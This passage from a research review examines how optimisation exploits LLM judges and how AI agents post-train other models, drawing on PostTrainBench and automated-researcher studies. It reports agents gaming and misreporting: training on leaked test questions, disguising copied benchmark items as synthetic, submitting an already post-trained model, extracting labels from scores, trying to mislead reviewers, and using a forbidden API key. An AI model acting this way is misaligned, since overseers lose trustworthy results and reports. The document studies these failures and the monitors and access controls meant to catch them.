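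In the *score-coupled* version, the loop accepted new rubric advice if the answers then scored higher. In the *decoupled* version, DecoEvo, it accepted new advice regardless of that score if the rubrics then covered more of what the task required, or if they could separate good answers from slightly worse ones that had previously received nearly equal scores. A third version never changed the rubric advice. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, graded with fixed criteria that the loops never saw.

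| Version | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Fixed rubric advice | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Score-coupled | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Decoupled | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

The score-coupled version did worse than fixed rubric advice in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On one set of health questions, it finished at 89.1 out of 100 under its own rubrics, but its score under the outside criteria peaked and then fell. Its rubrics also had less in common with the outside criteria than those written with fixed advice.

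This is unusually clear evidence of co-adaptation. The two evolving versions proposed changes in the same way but differed in how they accepted new rubric advice, so the acceptance rule very likely caused the difference in their results. The damage was modest, with scores 0.8 to 1.5 points lower than with fixed rubric advice. It might differ if separate models answered and graded, since a model may be more likely to agree with itself than with another model.

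*Elmes* (2026), a system that revises a prompt and its grading criteria together, saves some early answers as a safeguard and regrades them whenever the criteria change. Like the regrading test for co-trained judges, this can reveal that the criteria have become more lenient, but it could miss criteria that favour only the style of the newer answers.

### Weights, selection and prompts

A judge's errors can affect a system even if nobody changes the system's weights or prompt. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that selecting the candidates with the highest scores was enough to exploit a judge on a coding task. Making the judge commit to its own solution before judging the candidates prevented this. But on a task the judge couldn't solve, this defence made the results worse.

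Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes a common way to compare hacking through weights, selection and prompts. It seems natural that a more flexible method would do more harm, since it can move the model's answers further from where they started. Distance does limit the damage. Let $e$ be the judge's score for an answer minus its true quality, let $M$ be the width of the range in which $e$ can fall, and let $D$ be the KL divergence of the new answers from the old. Then the average error can change by at most

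$$M\sqrt{D/2}$$

If the judge can overrate an answer by up to one point and never underrates one, then $M = 1$, and a divergence of 0.02 can add at most 0.1 to the average error. At a divergence of 2, the limit is one point, which the error cannot exceed anyway. The formula holds for all three methods, but restricting the number of edits to a prompt does not restrict $D$, because a single line can change a model's behaviour completely.

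The harm also depends on where the judge's errors are. Wahi illustrates this with a model that has only five possible answers, which range in true quality from 0 to 0.9. A flexible formula represents training, and a more restricted one represents changing the prompt. The average true quality starts at 0.31, and the table gives the final averages, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Judge's main error | Training | Best of 4,096 answers | Changing the prompt |
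|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates two rare answers | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Overrates the most common answer | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

When the overrated answers were rare, training and selection first raised quality to almost 0.7, then lost much or all of the gain as they concentrated on those answers. The prompt formula was too restricted to concentrate on them as heavily. When the judge overrated the most common answer, all three methods reduced quality to almost zero. A loophole also matters more in reinforcement learning if the policy already uses it often.

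This is arithmetic about an invented model, so it can't show which method is most dangerous in practice. The real comparisons don't settle the question either, because their tasks and feedback differed too much to support a general ranking. GEPA's developers reported strong results against GRPO on their tasks, with fewer attempts. But *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes in social rules than a search that didn't change the weights, given the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of a set of loopholes that had since been closed.

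A flaw in a prompt is easier to find and undo than a habit in a model's weights. Anyone who read the agent's prompt in Wahi's field report could have seen the instruction to add boilerplate, and restoring the previous version would have removed it. But developers often combine prompt optimisation, selection and training, so a flaw can move from one to another. An optimised prompt may make a trick common, selection may favour the answers that use it, and another model may then train on those answers. Restoring the old prompt would not remove the trick from that model.

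## Agents that post-train other models

An *agent* is a language model that can run programs, search the web and work unattended for hours. It can train another model, whereas a prompt optimiser changes only the model's instructions. The agent finds or writes the data, picks a training method, sets the hyperparameters, looks at the results and tries again. In the experiments below, the agent's weights stay frozen, so only the model it trains can change.

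Programs tuned training runs long before language models could. In *population-based training*, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, many copies of a network train in parallel with different settings. At intervals, the program replaces the weights and settings of the worst copies with those of the best, then changes the new settings slightly at random. This program can vary only the settings its designers listed, whereas an agent can change anything it can write code for, including data it was told to leave alone.

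### Picking the best of many runs

Even an honest search can produce a misleading score. Suppose a developer tries 100 settings that all produce equally good models, each able to answer half of all questions of some kind. On a test of $n$ questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

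for 200 questions. If the errors are independent, the luckiest of the 100 models will on average score 2.5 standard errors too high. It will get about 59%, and the developer will seem to have found a setting worth nine points. The table gives this illusory gain in percentage points.

| Settings tried | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

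In practice the errors are correlated, because every model answers the same questions and similar models tend to get the same ones right. With a correlation of $\rho$, the illusory gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the gain from nine points to about six.

Usually some settings really are better than others. If true accuracy varies between settings with standard deviation $\tau$, and the test has standard error $\sigma$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is

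$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = 2$ and $\sigma = 3.5$, the best of 100 settings leads by about ten points, but only two and a half of those are real improvement. The rest would disappear on new questions. People who tune models by hand have the same problem on a smaller scale, because few of them try hundreds of settings.

### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can post-train small models. In each run, an agent received a pretrained model, a benchmark to improve, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for training AI, but no starter code, data or settings. Four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The team ran most of the leading agents three times on each combination, or 84 runs per agent, and the other agents once.

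The rules banned training on the benchmark's test questions, altering the scoring program and submitting a different model. A judge checked each run's code and data for violations, and a flagged run received the untrained model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter for more than 70 function names that appear in the benchmark, and started training on about 203,000 examples. That attempt timed out after almost six hours, so the agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples. The resulting model solved 28.7% of 150 HumanEval problems. A last attempt, with two passes over 30,000 examples, reached 37.3%. The agent's fees for the run were $4.62.

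HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the agent was comparing its versions on nearly the same questions that would decide its final score. The rules allowed this. The bias from choosing among two or three versions is small, but some agents wrote up to ten versions of a training script.

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents used GRPO, always after fine-tuning and with rewards for exact correct answers. Most of the agents' effort therefore went into searching for better data and settings, where a score that rises by chance can be mistaken for a real improvement.

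The table compares models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same models untrained and with the official versions that their developers post-trained. The second column gives scores for the untrained models when the prompt included a few worked examples. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks where official post-training adds fewer points.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official |
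|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Calling other programs (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
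| Overall | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

With the benchmarks weighted as in the paper, more than a third of the agent's gain came from BFCL, which tests whether a model can write a correctly formatted request to another program. Another quarter came from the science questions, where accuracy rose to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The untrained models had scored below chance largely because they gave answers in the wrong format. On the six benchmarks other than BFCL, the agent's models averaged 18.9, slightly less than the 19.4 that untrained models reached with examples in the prompt.

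The developers of the official models had the advantage of far more computing, but they had to make one model good at many things, while each agent trained for one benchmark. The agents won in a few cases. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's official version. A reported win on the science questions, by 33% to 31%, is much weaker evidence because the test has 448 questions, which gives a standard error of about two points, and this was the best result from many runs.

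Scores have risen quickly since. The version of *PostTrainBench* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 reports 27.9% for the best agent. The Chinese company Z.AI's August 2026 page on its own model, *GLM-5.3*, lists 39.8 for it and 41.8 for the best competitor. If Z.AI used the same benchmarks and weights, the best agents went from closing about a third of the gap between untrained and official models to more than three quarters within months.

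### Test questions in the training data

When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of them. The most common violation was downloading the test questions and training on them. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 science questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the benchmark.

Other agents hid test questions among examples they described as synthetic. Opus 4.6 labelled one such group as exact copies of BFCL samples 69 and 70. In another case it added a suffix to the names of HumanEval functions but left the logic, descriptions and tests the same.

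Some agents worked backwards from the scoring. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data for those failures. Engineers often study a model's mistakes, but these came from the test that was supposed to measure the result. Kimi K2.5 extracted the grading criteria from HealthBench's files. Opus 4.6 also introduced contamination indirectly, possibly by accident, when it trained on a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

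Kimi K2.5 also broke the rule against substituting models. After its attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced garbage, it submitted Qwen3-1.7B, which its developer had already post-trained. Kimi K2.5 gave this reason in a note in its script.

Contamination can be hard to recognise from scores alone. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) examined models that had seen test questions during pretraining and then went through clean post-training. Supervised fine-tuning inflated their scores only on the leaked tests. GRPO also raised their scores on similar tests that had not leaked, so a good score on a similar test doesn't rule out contamination. The agents in PostTrainBench leaked questions during post-training, mostly into supervised fine-tuning, so checking scores on a similar test might reveal the contamination more easily.

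### Do more capable agents cheat more?

Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that capability and rule-breaking are correlated, and that stronger agents are better at finding ways to cheat.

The other agents don't fit that pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, although the team also ran it three times. If each flag had been equally likely to go to either agent, the chance of all 12 going to Opus 4.6 would have been about 1 in 4,000. That estimate assumes the flags were independent, which they probably weren't, since eight of the 12 were on HumanEval. Still, the two agents behaved very differently despite having nearly equal skill.

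At the other end, Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 9.5%, and both cheated. The team ran each of them only once per combination, so four flags for either model would match Opus 4.6's rate of one flag per seven runs. GPT-5.3 Codex scored between the two groups and had one substantive flag.

Capable agents have more ways to cheat, because some methods, such as renaming functions to disguise a copied problem, take skill. Whether they use these methods seems to depend on the model. The judge can count only the cheating it detects, so an agent with no flags may have followed the rules or hidden its violations well. Nothing in the results suggests that Gemini hid violations.

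The flagged runs also don't explain Opus 4.6's high score, because they are scored as if the agent had achieved nothing. Undetected cheating could still have inflated some results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% on BFCL, trained three of the four models on that benchmark's test questions. The questions are stored online in a subset called "train", and the agent often didn't recognise them as test questions. The 89% presumably comes from a run that the judge cleared, so its validity depends on the judge not having missed any cheating.

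### Agents that study weak supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents at Anthropic a more open-ended research problem than training to a benchmark. The agents had to work out how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. Researchers use this problem as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

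The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student four billion. In the main task, they had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The team scored each training method by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with true labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and a student trained on true labels would reach 80%, a student supervised by the teacher reaches 64.6% at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at a PGR of 0.97.

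Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours, shared findings on a forum, and cost about $18,000. They improved faster when the team assigned each one a different research direction. Otherwise, most soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions.

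The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many tries on the same test questions. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large lead, but the agents also used other means to raise their scores.

Some agents trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. This is close to population-based training, except that the agents used the test set to select models. Other agents used their scores to extract correct answers. Each test question had two possible answers, so an agent could find the correct one by changing a single prediction and seeing whether its score rose. These agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

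On two other tasks, the agents avoided the research problem altogether. In mathematics, the task was to predict whether solutions were correct, and the agents noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. For computer programs, they grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more reliable. They also wrote tests and ran the programs, which gave them the labels without using the teacher or the student. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others, so the researchers used only the chat task for the main search.

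To test whether the discoveries worked beyond the chat task, the team applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, changing only the hyperparameters. The best method worked on both. The second, which relied on the student's own guesses before training, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those guesses were much worse.

The team also tried one method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong by comparing its labels with the student's own preferences, then trains the student on corrected labels. It improved the production model by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the way they asked the model for its preferences, which produced only weak signals on this data. They tried only one way of asking,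 so the result shows that the method did not transfer in its existing form. It is little evidence about whether the method that had reached 0.97 would transfer.

### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a broader set of tests and stricter rules. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not use a stronger model's answers or any benchmark data.

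For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The team measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method can't score well if it neglects one benchmark. The team also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

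The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. Nearly three quarters of all the methods trained the model partly on its own output. The conditions were far from those that lead to model collapse, because this training was usually a brief correction, with outside tests used to select which versions to keep.

Three further checks used tests or models outside the search. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about in all ten cases, a result that would occur by chance about once in 1,000 attempts. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an automated audit called Petri, where one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns of conversation, the trained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length.

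The comparison with people is less conclusive. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while each agent team's score was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best score biases the agents' results upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, the bias would be about 2.6 standard errors. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which may be partly because the geometric mean heavily penalises first attempts.

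Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help either. The agents tended to settle on approaches already favoured in the published literature. To reduce flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers.

In an early test on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a better result than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4, but the two tests measured different things. Here the agent was optimising the same audit that produced the final score, and the ten failures are only part of what Anthropic's own alignment training has to cover.

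### Which controls caught what

Public benchmarks are hard to hide from an agent with internet access. Wen and colleagues removed all the labels from the agents' workspaces, but each score the agents received still revealed a little about the labels. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

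Chen and colleagues had the operating system block the agents' access to a hidden benchmark and didn't tell them it existed. They then used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer fully held out for the later tests. The resulting bias was probably small, since the top score among five equally good methods is on average only about 1.2 standard errors too high, compared with 2.6 for the top score among 150. They didn't use the Petri audit to select anything in the main experiments, so it is the least affected by selection of the three checks.

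A hidden test has to differ from the visible one in more than its questions. In the first study, shortcuts in the mathematics and programming tasks also worked on test sets taken from harder problems or other competitions. In the second, methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, which suggests that the tests' variety mattered as well as their secrecy.

Audits can catch cheating that scores don't reveal. In the follow-up, one monitor checked the code of every method before training, and another checked that the agent's written description matched the code. A third read the agents' full records afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that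 imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some cases counted twice. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, because of a lucky rerun.

The true rate could be higher. The agents and the monitors that checked their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and model judges have exploitable flaws. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Many of the violations in PostTrainBench were easy to find because the agents had described them in comments, but developers can't count on agents to do that.

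Blocking an agent's access to a resource works better than telling the agent not to use it. In PostTrainBench, agents had an API key for OpenAI's models so that they could score some benchmarks, and were told not to use it for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. After several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway, perhaps because the instruction was no longer in its context. A key that worked only inside the scoring program would have prevented this. Similarly, agents in Wahi's prompt loops copied saved answers until they lost access to the files.

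Some restrictions may barely reduce performance. Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they cut off internet access in a trial on flattery. Removing the initial survey of published research lowered the best result from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each condition had only one run.

Testing a method on a larger model helps check whether it depends on a quirk of the small one, which the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 suggests can happen. It is a poor check for cheating, because a large model trained on leaked test questions will also score well on them, and a benchmark that measures the wrong thing will do so at any model size. The larger models in the follow-up's main transfer tests had at most 14 billion parameters, so those tests also don't show whether the methods work at the scale of a production system.
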